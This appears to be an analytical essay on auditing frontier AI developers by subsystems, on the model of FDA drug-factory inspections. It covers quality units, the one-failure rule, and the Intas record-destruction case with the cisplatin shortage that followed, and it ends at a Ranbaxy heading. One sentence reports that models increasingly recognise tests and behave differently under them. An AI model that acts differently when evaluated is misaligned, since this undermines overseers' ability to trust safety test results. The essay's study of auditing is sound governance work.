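# Auditing AI Developers as Linked Subsystems, on the Model of Drug Inspection

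## What it means to audit a company by subsystems

In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation, gathers evidence, and reports whether the organisation's statements are accurate or whether it meets applicable standards. Accountants audit company finances, and government inspectors audit drug factories. This definition is close to the one in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI.

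Many of the things an auditor examines are controls, which are individual safeguards or procedures such as a required test, an approval step or a restriction on who may enter a room. Even a small factory has a great many controls, and the auditor must combine the findings on them into one judgement about the company. The simplest method is a checklist audit, in which the auditor judges each control separately and reports the tally. In an audit by subsystems, the auditor first groups the controls by subsystem. A subsystem is a set of related operations that auditors inspect as a unit, such as everything a drug maker does to receive, store and test its ingredients. The auditor then judges whether each subsystem works as a whole and what its state implies for the others.

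The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug makers by subsystem. Its instructions to investigators, *Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2017), divide a factory's work into six subsystems, one of which oversees the rest. The instructions were still in use in mid-2026, when a newer manual for pre-approval inspections (FDA, 2026) referred inspectors to them. Whether the method would suit AI companies depends on how those companies work and what the method assumes.

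### How developers make and release a model

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level, which Brundage and colleagues define as within one year of the best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, divides the work into six stages. Staff first collect and clean the training data, and may remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from that data. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, then test it and repeat the process until it meets their specification. Next, engineers build a product around the model, with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful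 requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a product built around models such as GPT-5. The company then releases the product to the public or to chosen customers. It can also use the model internally, where outsiders see little of it. After release, the developer monitors how the product behaves and keeps changing it, so the stages overlap a good deal.

Some operations run through all of these stages, so the stages alone can't serve as the subsystems. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft is much the same job before release as after it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, arranges the company's safeguards roughly by stage: sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse after public release. The FDA's groups are a mixture,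 since packaging is a stage of drug making while laboratory work and equipment upkeep go on throughout.

Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy covering which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These frameworks center on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company tightens its security and adds restrictions on use.

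OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, works with two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical it requires safeguards during development too, whatever its plans for release. An internal group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In August 2026 the company announced, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, preliminary evidence that a coming model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On the same day Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. (Hugging Face is a company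 that hosts AI models.)

Auditors need a standard to audit against, so it is awkward for them when a company rewrites its safety framework. An FDA investigator must tie each deficiency to a requirement in the statute or the regulations, and may not cite the agency's own guidance as the justification. An AI developer, however, writes its own safety framework and can change it. Legislators have begun to limit that freedom. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

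### Auditing a company and evaluating a model

Evaluating a model means measuring something about it, such as how well it finds flaws in software or how often it complies when a user asks for dangerous instructions. Companies and governments rely partly on these results in decisions about releases, but the results have known weaknesses. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risk in a test does not show that the risk is low.

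An audit of the company covers different questions, such as whether staff tested the same version that customers received, who set the pass mark, whether a manager with a deadline could move it, and what happened the last time a model failed. A model can do well on every test at a company with no reliable way to stop a bad one. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for measuring organisations as well as models, so their audits include evaluations. But in their survey of outside assessments as of December 2025, most covered technical systems, often just the models, and comparatively few covered how the company was run.

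### Ten controls, nine passes

Suppose an AI developer has ten controls. It filters dangerous material out of its training data and restricts who can copy the model. It tests the model for dangerous abilities, pays outsiders to attack it, blocks harmful requests, and vets certain customers. It logs what its staff do with the model, requires sign-off on changes, and has a procedure for reporting incidents. The tenth control is a small team that checks whether the other nine work.

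A visiting auditor finds that nine controls pass but the checking team fails, because its members have been signing reports for months without opening them.

On a simple count of passes, this company scores nine out of ten. A rival with an excellent checking team and sloppy customer vetting would get the same score, though the two companies are in different condition. The FDA concedes that it cannot practically audit every aspect of every factory on every visit, and an auditor of an AI developer would have to rely on the company's own records for the same reason. Where this company's checking team produced those records, a pass is no more reliable than the team's sign-off, which nobody should have trusted.

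Even if the auditor tested all nine controls directly and they all work today, those results can be a poor guide to the company a year later. Suppose, for illustration, that each control has a 5% chance of lapsing in any given quarter, independently of the others, and that only the checking team would notice. If that team does nothing, the chance that all nine still work is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, after three months and 0.95³⁶, or about 16%, after a year. A working team would have found and repaired most of the lapses along the way.

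A checklist could distinguish the two companies by giving the tenth control more weight, perhaps half the points. That is a reasonable change, but a weight only reflects how much a control matters by itself. The other nine passes would still count as passes, even though the finding about the checking team is a reason to doubt some of them. An auditor who retests those nine controls because of the tenth has begun to audit by subsystems, even if they still use a checklist.

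The FDA recognizes this fault in drug factories. It lists a "pattern of failure to assess other systems" among its examples of serious problems in the subsystem that oversees the rest.

### Lists in an inspection by subsystems

FDA investigators still work from lists, one for each subsystem. The list for the overseeing subsystem has twelve entries, from complaint reviews to staff training, and the FDA expects an investigator to cover all of them, though some in more depth than others. The list for materials is longer and includes details as small as a visual check on each lot of containers. Someone who watched an investigator for an hour might not be able to tell which kind of audit it was.

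Inspecting by subsystem differs from working through a plain checklist in how the findings are used. Investigators write them up under a separate caption for each subsystem, in order of importance, and merge repeated or similar observations into one. Ten mislabelled drums may therefore become a single entry, so the number of entries is nearly useless as a score. When a check in one subsystem goes badly, the investigator may also widen the inspection to a subsystem that was not in the original plan, whereas a plain checklist stays the same throughout the visit.

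The FDA tells its staff to base their initial decision about a firm on how serious and how frequent the problems are. Many of its examples describe a "pattern of failure" to investigate discrepancies, keep raw laboratory data, or follow approved methods. The number of failures matters because one missing record is only a slip, while forty are a pattern. Other faults count without any pattern, such as never having validated a production process (shown that it reliably yields what it should). The FDA has no pass mark, and good labelling does not make up for a bad laboratory.

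Brundage and colleagues worry that audits of AI companies could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Grouping checks by subsystem doesn't prevent this, because an inspector can tick through six short lists as mindlessly as one long one.

### Three claims inside the method

Inspecting by subsystems saves work because it allows inspectors to conclude more than they have directly seen. It rests on three claims:

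1. A subsystem found sound for one product is sound for all the products that use it.
2. A fault in one subsystem is a reason to look in the others.
3. One failed subsystem condemns the firm.

These three claims are easy to confuse, but someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two. Under the claim about products, an inspector can extend a favorable finding across products, but only within a single subsystem. None of the three claims lets an inspector infer that the laboratory is sound because the warehouse is.

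The FDA says that if a subsystem is adequate, "it should be adequate for all profile classes", meaning all categories of drug product. The reasoning is that a firm receives and tests its ingredients in the same way whether they end up in tablets or ointment, so a few well-chosen products can represent the rest. This works only to the extent that products share the same operations, and the FDA allows for exceptions, such as making water for injection, which only some products need. At an AI developer, an auditor would want to know whether the people who tested the flagship model also tested the version built for a single large customer, by the same procedure and with as much time. If they did not, the auditor could draw a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about the flagship, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

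The claim that a fault is a reason to look elsewhere is the most modest of the three. The FDA holds only that problems in one subsystem "may indicate deficiencies" in others. For the advice to be worth following, faults have to cluster. If A and B are two subsystems, the requirement is

P(B is faulty | A is faulty) > P(B is faulty),

which is to say that a fault in A makes a fault in B more likely than it would otherwise be. If faults struck subsystems independently, an inspector who followed them from one to the next would do no better than one who picked at random. It seems plausible that they do cluster, given that the subsystems of a firm share managers, a budget and whoever is supposed to be checking. But that is a claim about how firms fail, and it needs evidence from firms.

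Condemning the whole firm is different, because it follows a rule for reaching a verdict and involves no prediction. The FDA considers a firm "out of control if any one system is out of control". This rule could be sensible even when the other five subsystems are in perfect order, since a contaminated drug harms the patient however well the firm has labelled it.

It is less obvious that the rule suits AI developers, who often build their safeguards on the opposite principle. Under what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls defence-in-depth, a company stacks several independent layers of protection so that if one fails, the others still prevent harm. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently. One attack in a thousand gets through all three. If one layer is removed, one in a hundred gets through, which is ten times worse but may still be tolerable, so condemning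 the company for one failed layer looks too harsh. However, the layers will not fail independently if all three depend on the same checking team. An auditor who finds that this team isn't doing its job has learned something about every layer, and has a much better case for condemning the company than one who finds a single faulty filter. The FDA's rule, as written, treats the two findings alike, provided that each puts its subsystem out of control.

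## How the FDA inspects a drug factory as six subsystems

US law judges a drug partly by how it was made. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker did not follow current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the legally binding rules for making drugs. The FDA tells its staff that they can act against a firm with deficient practices even if the samples they collect are fine. This makes sense because testing a tablet usually destroys it, so nobody can test every tablet. FDA investigators therefore have to examine the firm as well as the drug, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do the same with AI developers.

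The instructions for these inspections are in Compliance Program 7356.002. The 2017 version sets out the method in 29 pages, and the FDA kept the six subsystems and the coverage rules when it revised the document in October 2022. Most of the instructions concern surveillance inspections, which are routine and need no trigger. A for-cause inspection follows a complaint, a recall or some other sign of trouble, or checks whether a firm has made the repairs it promised. Before a surveillance visit, FDA staff compile a dossier of the site's past inspections, recalls, customer complaints and full list of products, which gives the investigator some idea of where to look.

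### What each subsystem contains

For each subsystem the FDA gives examples of faults serious enough to lead to enforcement. The last column has one from each list.

| Subsystem | What it contains | A serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The quality unit's reviews and approvals, such as approving changes and releasing batches; evaluation of defects and returned drugs | Repeatedly failing to investigate discrepancies and complaints |
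| Facilities and equipment | Buildings, maintenance, calibration and cleaning; utilities that never enter the drug, such as ventilation | Contamination with filth, or a demonstrated route for it |
| Materials | Ingredients, containers and closures; water and gases that become part of the drug; storage and distribution | Releasing materials that do not meet their specifications |
| Production | Mixing ingredients, making the tablets or other dosage form, tests during manufacture, process validation | Never having validated the process |
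| Packaging and labeling | Storing, issuing and examining labels; packaging operations | Loose control that could put the wrong label on a drug |
| Laboratory control | Testing, the development and validation of test methods, and the stability program, which checks how well a drug keeps | Repeatedly failing to keep raw data |

The FDA formed the six subsystems by sorting the subparts of 21 CFR 211, the CGMP rules for finished drugs, into groups that roughly follow the course of manufacture. Some of the boundaries look arbitrary. For example, steam for heating belongs to facilities and equipment, but water that goes into the drug belongs to materials. The FDA promised to adjust the groups with experience, but they are the same six it used in 2002.

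The groups also overlap. The subparts on personnel and on records belong to all six subsystems, and the quality subsystem draws on seven of the ten subparts in the scheme. If a firm doesn't train its staff, the fault may lie in several subsystems. The investigator enters it only once on Form FDA 483, the list of observations that the firm's management receives, because the FDA's software accepts each citation only once per form. The entry goes under the first subsystem on the form, and the full inspection report mentions the others. Anyone who used these forms to study whether faults cluster across subsystems would therefore undercount the overlap.

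### The quality unit and the two-phase review

Section 211.22 of the regulations requires every firm to have a quality unit (officially, a "quality control unit"). The unit has the authority to approve or reject all ingredients, containers, packaging, labels and finished drugs, including drugs that another company makes for the firm under contract. It approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It can also review production records to make sure that staff made no errors or fully investigated any they made.

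Under these rules, a production manager has no authority to release a batch that the quality unit has rejected. The unit's members still work for the firm, however, so the check required by law is an internal one, and the FDA inspects whether it works.

Inspectors can also turn the same regulation into a checklist. A 72-page inspection form from the State of Connecticut (2022) asks whether the quality unit's responsibilities and procedures are in writing and whether staff follow them, and the inspector marks "Yes", "No" or "Advised". A quality unit could get a "Yes" even if it had never rejected a batch.

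FDA investigators inspect the quality subsystem in two phases. They first evaluate whether the quality unit has reviewed and approved the firm's procedures for production and quality, and whether those procedures and the related records are adequate for their purpose. They then study the data the subsystem has collected, looking for quality problems that lead into other subsystems. The data include complaints, rejected batches, returned drugs, failed stability tests and records of changes. They also include a review of each product, done at least once a year, which should cover representative batches and identify trends.

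Suppose an investigator reads a tablet maker's complaint file and finds eleven customers reporting crumbled tablets, all since March. The change records show that the firm switched to a cheaper binding agent in February. The quality unit approved the switch without asking whether the firm needed to validate the process again. The investigator now has questions about three other subsystems, just from reading records. How did the materials staff check the new supplier's test results? Did production still meet its limits for tablet hardness? Did the laboratory put any of the new tablets into its stability program, and if so, what did it find?

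The FDA never skips the quality subsystem because it is the one place in the factory where information about the other five should come together. An inspector with little time therefore learns more there than anywhere else.

The obvious weakness of the second phase is that its data come from the firm. If nobody at the tablet maker had logged the complaints, the file would have looked clean. The FDA has some protection against this because investigators judge the record-keeping itself in the first phase. If they find serious problems in that phase, they have little reason to trust the data in the second. They should also watch staff at work whenever possible to see whether they follow the written procedures. Checking the quality unit's work may take investigators briefly into other subsystems. They can review the quality subsystem before entering the production areas or alongside another subsystem,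 whichever suits the firm.

### How much an inspector must cover

The FDA defines a drug manufacturing inspection as covering at least two of the six subsystems, including quality. An abbreviated inspection normally covers quality and at least one other subsystem. A full inspection covers quality and at least three others, so even a full inspection may leave up to two subsystems unexamined.

The FDA conducts full inspections of firms that drift in and out of compliance and of newly registered sites, where investigators should cover every subsystem that applies. It also conducts one when a firm has changed something important since its last full inspection, such as adopting technology that requires new expertise. A frontier AI developer would meet that last condition nearly every time. The abbreviated option is for firms with a satisfactory record, no significant recalls and little change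 in what they make. A company that performs only part of the work, such as a contract laboratory, may have just two of the six subsystems, and inspecting those two then counts as a full inspection.

FDA managers should rotate the optional subsystems from one abbreviated inspection to the next. If each visit covers quality and one other subsystem, inspectors need five visits to cover all six. In 2002, when the FDA aimed to inspect every firm every two years, inspectors on that schedule would have checked the quality subsystem at every visit but the laboratory, for example, only once in ten years.

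When investigators choose products to represent the rest, they start with difficult ones, such as drugs given in very low doses and drugs whose effective dose is close to a harmful one. The FDA gives calamine lotion as an example of a lower-priority product.

The FDA can classify a whole firm after inspecting the minimum of two subsystems. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a failure. Documenting one failed subsystem shows that something is badly wrong, but an investigator who finds two in order has seen little or nothing of the other four. The FDA fills the gap with the firm's past record and the quality unit's information about the rest of the factory. In *Understanding FDA Inspections and Data Webinar*, Pitts (2023) said that inspections typically find over 90 to 95% of drug makers compliant. Many of those firms may well have six sound subsystems, but passing an abbreviated inspection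 does not establish that.

### When one subsystem is out of control

The FDA considers a firm to be in a state of control when its conditions and practices give adequate assurance of the quality, strength, identity and purity of its drugs. A subsystem is out of control when its products lack that assurance, and one such subsystem puts the whole firm out of control. Under this definition, a single failed control, such as an uncalibrated thermometer, does not trigger the rule, but a laboratory's inability to show that any of its results are reliable does.

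The instructions for all six subsystems use the more cautious wording that a fault "may indicate deficiencies" in other subsystems. Inspectors can therefore treat a fault in any subsystem, such as a dirty warehouse, as a reason to suspect the others, including the quality unit.

How many faults does it take for a subsystem to fail? The FDA answers with examples, 37 in all, and 25 of them begin with the word "pattern". All five of the examples for the quality subsystem are patterns:

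- failing to review or approve procedures
- failing to document operations as required
- failing to review documentation
- failing to investigate and resolve discrepancies, failures, deviations and complaints
- failing to assess other subsystems to make sure they comply

The instructions don't specify how many lapses make a pattern, so two investigators could reasonably disagree about a firm with four or five. Most of the other twelve examples are things the firm never did, such as validating its test methods or computerized processes.

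A failure to investigate discrepancies appears in the lists for all six subsystems, and a failure to control changes appears in every list except the one for quality, where change control is one of the quality unit's own duties. Either fault in a production line or laboratory also suggests a failure in the unit that is supposed to oversee it. If an investigator finds forty unexplained test failures in the laboratory, the laboratory has a problem, and the quality unit either did not notice or did not act. The same two themes recur in FDA's *Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Process Inspection* (2025), the program for factories that make the component of a drug that produces its effect. The program gives 17 examples of serious deficiencies and assigns each to one or more subsystems. Only two belong to all six: failing to ensure that data are accurate and honest, and having no formal process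 for controlling changes.

Every inspection ends in one of three classifications. "No action indicated" means that the FDA found nothing that calls for action, and "voluntary action indicated" leaves the corrections to the firm. The most serious is "official action indicated" (OAI), which opens the way to regulatory action. Under the 2017 instructions, an inspection should receive an initial OAI classification if the report documents that one or more subsystems are out of control. The steps after that are as follows:

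1. Within two days of closing the inspection, the field office enters an alert that an OAI classification is possible.
2. Within 45 days, it sends its written analysis and the evidence to the Office of Manufacturing Quality, part of the FDA's drug center.
3. That office makes the final classification within another 45 days and sends the firm a letter with the decision. It can overrule the field office.
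4. If the classification stands, the office takes action within 90 days of the letter.

A firm may therefore wait about six months between the end of an inspection and the FDA's action. If investigators see an imminent danger to health, they and the Office of Manufacturing Quality can close the inspection early and act at once. The action is often a warning letter, and the FDA then classifies every category of drug the firm makes as unacceptable. It also uses inspection results to assess factories named in pending drug applications, so a failed inspection can delay drugs the firm doesn't yet sell. These deadlines may have changed since. *This Week at FDA*, a news round-up from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reports that the drug center and the inspections office have agreed on a new way of coordinating their work.

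Splitting the decision between two offices seems wise to me only if the people at headquarters can see enough of the evidence. The FDA requires a documented analysis, which helps them do so.

### Exceptions to the rule

To finish inspecting one subsystem, an investigator may have to follow some items into another, but the FDA does not require full coverage of the second subsystem, or count this work as full coverage. The investigator with the crumbling tablets can read the file on the new supplier and leave the rest of the materials subsystem alone. If the file is in order, the investigator still has no grounds for reporting that the firm stores its ingredients properly.

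The program for active ingredients that took effect on September 2, 2025, has a more important exception. When a deficiency can't be generalized to every category of product, the FDA may still consider the unaffected categories acceptable. For example, if a site makes one ingredient by fermentation and another by chemical synthesis, a fault confined to the fermentation tanks need not count against the synthetic product. Because inspecting one process can't substitute for inspecting the other, an inspection of production at such a site should include both.

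This exception is hard to fully reconcile with the rest of the document. The FDA also writes that the failure of a subsystem "puts all of the manufacturer's APIs at risk" (active pharmaceutical ingredients), and that a warning letter should normally make every category unacceptable. Perhaps the exception is meant for deficiencies that fall short of a failed subsystem, though the FDA does not say so. But if the drug center refuses to approve a recommended warning letter or other regulatory action, all the categories should be recorded as acceptable.

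The one-failure rule has softer wording in the 2025 program. A firm is "not in a sufficient state of control" if any subsystem is significantly noncompliant, to the point where nobody can adequately ensure the ingredient's quality, identity and purity. I think the change matters little, because the 2017 rule also applied only where that assurance was missing.

The FDA has never published detailed CGMP regulations for makers of active ingredients, as it has for makers of finished drugs. Investigators rely on the general duty in the statute and use an international guideline, ICH Q7, to judge good practice, though they may not cite it in their observations. The six subsystems still work much the same way for these makers. This suggests that inspectors can use the method, including on AI developers, before anyone has written detailed rules, provided that the firm has some binding duty to meet.

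### Scarce inspectors and the versions since 2002

The FDA designed the method to make better use of a limited number of inspectors. In the 2002 version, it wrote that "there are not enough FDA resources to audit every aspect" of every factory on every visit. The FDA already used a few products to represent a whole category, and now it would use a few categories to judge the firm as a whole. It also designed the method because Congress had shortened the time for decisions on new drugs, and reviewers could decide faster if one visit settled the status of everything a factory made.

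Both reasons concern efficiency, and neither is evidence that faults in one subsystem predict faults in another. The method may still be accurate, but an agency with more inspectors for each firm might have chosen to inspect all six every time. Auditors of frontier AI developers may have that many inspectors for each firm, since there are few such developers.

In the gentler wording of the 2017 version, auditing everything is "not practical". By then the FDA had also dropped the fixed interval between inspections. Until 2012 the law required it to inspect domestic factories every two years and had no comparable rule for foreign ones. Congress then told the agency to choose both kinds of site by risk. Drug inspectors have remained scarce. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA official* that the agency had 200 of them for human and animal drugs in March 2026 and planned to hire 45 more. In August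 two agency officials, writing for the FDA (2026), still described its inspection resources as "finite". The agency conducted more than 17,000 inspections across all kinds of products in fiscal year 2025.

The 2017 revision kept the six subsystems and the one-failure rule but changed what an investigator does after finding a serious fault. In 2002, an investigator who had completed two subsystems and found serious problems could, with approval, cut a full inspection down to an abbreviated one. This follows from the one-failure rule, because once one subsystem has failed, more time at the factory cannot change the verdict on the firm. In the 2017 version, such findings are instead grounds for expanding an abbreviated inspection into a full one. The extra time gives a better idea of how far the problems extend, which matters to whoever has to fix them.

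Follow-up inspections became narrower, however. In 2002 the FDA expected a firm that had failed an inspection to address all of its operations in its correction plan, and told inspectors to use the full inspection option when they returned. In 2017 follow-up inspections focused on the areas of concern, and the FDA decided case by case whether to add other subsystems. It still advised full coverage if the warning letter had resulted from an abbreviated inspection.

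The next version took effect on October 17, 2022 (Morgan Lewis, *FDA Embraces Alternative Tools for Inspecting Facilities*, 2022). It reflected the agency's use of alternatives to visiting a factory, which it had relied on heavily during the pandemic. It also included a new section on assessing the risk of nitrosamines, impurities that can cause cancer (Eglovitch, *FDA addresses alternative inspection tools, expectations for nitrosamine assessments in updated CPGs*, 2022). The basic method stayed in place, and in 2023 Pitts still described an inspection by six subsystems in which investigators always assess quality.

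### Practices beyond the legal minimum

The 2022 revision also lets investigators record "mature quality practices that exceed CGMP requirements", and an attachment gives examples. Covington's *FDA Introduces Focus on Quality Maturity Metrics in Preapproval and Surveillance Inspections* (2022) quotes the passage and says this was the first time the inspection programs had asked investigators to assess anything above the legal requirements. The FDA says it uses what it learns to support regulatory decisions, including more flexible oversight.

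The FDA uses "quality management maturity" to mean that a drug maker has consistent, reliable and robust ways of meeting its quality goals and keeps improving them. The agency has a separate program to encourage this, which aims to foster a culture of quality, recognize firms that do well, suggest improvements, and reduce the risk of drug shortages. Ordinary inspections help little with these aims because they are designed to find out whether a firm has failed. Two firms can both pass even though one is far more likely to keep its production lines running.

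Drug companies worried that investigators would treat a lack of maturity as a violation. Covington wrote that a firm could receive an observation on Form 483 for falling short of a standard that no law requires, or that the FDA could use the firm's perceived immaturity as evidence to support regulatory action. A presentation at a Parenteral Drug Association conference called for a clear separation between maturity ratings and regulatory compliance (PDA, 2023). Companies also had commercial concerns, and the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) told the FDA that manufacturers did not want to share their assessments with the buyers of their drugs.

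The FDA already required investigators to tie each observation to a legal requirement, so the fear of being cited for immaturity alone seems overstated. The worry that immaturity will be used as supporting evidence is harder to dismiss. Deciding whether a subsystem has failed takes judgement, and an investigator who has just noted that a firm does only the minimum may judge its other faults more harshly. If mature firms earn lighter oversight, less mature firms are also worse off by comparison, even though they obey the law.

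### One-day visits

In April 2026 the FDA began a pilot of one-day site visits, which it calls "inspectional assessments". It had completed about 46 of them when it announced the pilot on May 6 (FDA, 2026). They cover food, biologics, medical products and clinical research as well as drug making. The visits are meant for low-risk sites, and investigators can stay longer if they find something significant, as they did in some of the first visits.

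It isn't clear how the six subsystems fit into a one-day inspection. When Richardson and Snow (2026) described the pilot in mid-May, in *One Day at a Time*, the FDA had not released detailed instructions for the visits. They noted that a full inspection usually covers at least four subsystems and an abbreviated one at least two, and that the FDA does not formally classify one-day visits under that scheme. They expected investigators to walk through the site, read a few records, check that the firm does what it has registered to do, and see whether it has corrected earlier faults. An investigator could do all of that without completing the two-phase review of the quality subsystem, the only part of an ordinary inspection that the FDA treats as indispensable.

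The choice of sites therefore matters a great deal. The FDA uses AI to help identify low-risk facilities, but Richardson and Snow point out that it has not disclosed which tools it uses, what data go into them, or what threshold it sets for low risk. A firm that looks safe because it records few complaints might be a poor candidate for a short visit, since its records may be incomplete. Bad records make the second phase of the quality review unreliable for the same reason.

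Most of the first 46 one-day visits ended with no action indicated, but this is weak evidence that a day is enough. If 5 to 10% of drug makers fail an ordinary inspection, a random 46 would include only about two to five failures, and the FDA chose these sites because it thought them safer than most, so even fewer would be expected. The FDA said it would measure the length of the visits, how often investigators extend them, and how useful the findings are for judging risk, but none of these measures would reveal a fault that the investigator missed. To find such faults, the agency could send a second team to fully inspect some of the sites that had just passed. The FDA planned to continue the pilot through the fiscal year, which ended on September 30, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA announces one-day inspection pilot for low-risk facilities* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *FDA's One-Day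 Inspectional Assessments Pilot* (2026) reported no sign that the resignation of the commissioner who announced the pilot would change the plan.

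## Three drug makers whose quality units failed

FDA investigators depend on a firm's quality unit for much of what they learn about the rest of the factory. At Intas Pharmaceuticals, Ranbaxy Laboratories and Purolea Cosmetics Lab, the people responsible for quality were not doing their job, and at Intas and Ranbaxy the firm's own records were also false. These cases are well documented because the firms failed badly, so they can't show how often a firm with a bad quality unit still has sound production. They are more useful for showing how investigators found the faults and how far one fault led to others.

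### Intas and the truck full of torn records

Intas, an Indian maker of generic drugs, made injectable cancer drugs for the US market at a plant near Ahmedabad. When three FDA investigators arrived on November 22, 2022, they found torn records in plastic bags under a laboratory staircase and in a scrap room in the injectables area. A truck loaded with more bags was parked about 150 meters from the plant, waiting for clearance to leave. Staff helped the investigators piece together some of the scraps, which included weighing slips and test printouts for drugs on sale in the United States.

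A laboratory officer admitted that he had torn up printouts when he heard that the investigators were heading for the room where staff weigh samples. He also admitted that he had later poured acid over the pieces. His test results had been too scattered. An assistant manager noticed at about 2 p.m. and immediately told a senior manager, who still had not opened an investigation when the FDA team discussed the matter with the firm six days later. The laboratory's general manager told one investigator that an employee had spilled acid on the floor and wiped it up with tissues.

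This first evidence came from the laboratory, but staff in production and engineering had been destroying records too. The engineers kept an unofficial paper log of alarms about air pressure, humidity and temperature. When the investigators checked the official system for the log's comments from two days in November, they found none of them. Since August 2020 the firm had logged five cases of lost documents, blamed them mainly on "personnel error", and taken corrective action in only one. On the form they left with Intas, the investigators described a "cascade of failure" in the quality unit's oversight of documents.

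Some of the faults could not be found from the records alone. Staff swab surfaces and set out culture plates to check that a room is clean enough for sterile work, then count the microbial colonies that grow. The investigators examined some of the plates soon after the laboratory had counted them. One plate, from a surface in the cleanest grade of area, had growth on it, although one analyst had reported no colonies and a second had checked the count. The FDA's *Warning Letter 320-23-20* (2023) notes that Intas had reported no results outside its limits for such areas from January 2020 until the inspection, almost three years later.

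The laboratory also measured impurities by chromatography, which separates a sample into its components and plots each one as a peak. The area under a peak gives the quantity, so the measured quantity depends on where the software draws the baseline. Analysts were adjusting the baseline by hand in ways that produced passing results, and reviewers looked only at the final plot. In one case, the software's original result for a drug stored for 36 months would have required an investigation. An analyst moved the baseline so that the new result didn't require one, and Intas used that result to support a longer shelf life.

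In production, an investigator watched an employee change the recorded time of an operation. The quality staff didn't review the electronic logs that would have revealed the change. Intas had also run a batch to test whether one of its manufacturing processes was reliable, found too much of an impurity, and left the failure out of its validation report. It later rejected a commercial batch because of high impurity results.

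The FDA's letter to Intas of July 28, 2023 listed five violations, with the quality unit's failure first. Three of the others concerned the laboratory and one concerned production. According to FDA data reproduced in RegDataLab's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited*, the inspection ended in the most serious classification, Official Action Indicated (OAI), and investigators also cited the plant's environmental monitoring, which belongs to the facilities subsystem. At least four of the six subsystems therefore had faults. The FDA had cited similar faults in May 2019, and Intas had promised specific corrections.

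The agency placed the plant on an import alert on June 1, 2023, six months after the inspection ended. Under an import alert, officials can detain a firm's drugs at the border without examining them.

Intas had trouble at other plants too. The FDA inspected a second site near Ahmedabad in May 2023, and a second *Warning Letter* again listed the quality unit's failure first. *FDA warning letters address CGMP, clinical study plan failures* (Eglovitch, 2023) reported that this plant had manipulated its counts of particles and defects to keep products within rejection limits. A third plant, at Dehradun, received *Warning Letter 320-26-57* (2026) for manufacturing violations. Shared management could well explain why three plants failed. But the FDA had good reason to inspect the sister plants closely, so it might have found more problems there than at an average manufacturer even if the plants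 were no worse.

### The cisplatin shortage

Intas halted production at the first plant in December 2022, according to Contract Pharma's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Receives Another Warning Letter from FDA* (2023). MDedge reported that the plant had supplied more than half of the US market for cisplatin, an old chemotherapy drug. Peters, Stabenow and Slotkin (2023), three members of Congress, told the FDA that at least 50,000 Americans relied on cisplatin and that a unit generally cost less at wholesale than a side of fries.

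At such prices, other manufacturers had little reason to keep spare capacity. Cisplatin went onto the FDA's shortage list in February 2023, and carboplatin, a related drug, followed in April. By May, 70% of cancer centers did not have enough cisplatin, according to a survey quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer drug shortage ends*. According to *Methotrexate Scarcity Among Children's Oncology Group Institutions*, Intas also withdrew its injectable methotrexate, another cancer drug, and its US distributor had held 33% of the market for that drug.

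Fresenius Kabi and Pfizer made more carboplatin, but not enough to end the shortage. KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics* explains that carboplatin and cisplatin need special sterile production lines, which a manufacturer can't expand or change without FDA approval. On June 2 the FDA announced that it would allow imports of cisplatin made in China. By September the supply was back to nearly 100% of its earlier level, according to the White House's *Strengthening the Supply Chain for Cancer Drugs* (2023), which attributes the recovery to increased output from other manufacturers and 14 imported lots. The FDA's commissioner said on June 28, 2024, that supply exceeded demand.

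Penn Medicine reports that the use of platinum drugs (the group that includes cisplatin) in patients with advanced cancer fell by 2.7% between February 2023 and January 2024 compared with the year before, and by 15.1% at the worst point, in June. The researchers estimated that about 1,000 patients were affected nationwide. They found no difference in mortality after a median of 7.6 months, probably because doctors had effective alternatives. However, the follow-up was short, and the study did not cover patients with earlier-stage cancers whom doctors were hoping to cure.

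The inspection clearly led to the shutdown, but Intas shut the plant itself, and the formal verdict on the firm came much later. In Citeline's *US FDA's Cavazzoni Criticizes Plant Shutdown That Triggered Serious Cisplatin Shortage*, Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug center, faults the company for not contacting the agency first. Some accounts nonetheless blame the FDA's one-failure rule. Becker's Hospital Review attributes the shortage to the FDA halting imports from the plant in late 2022, but the FDA's own letters date the import alert to June 2023, four months after cisplatin went onto the shortage list.

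### Ranbaxy and the dates on its tests

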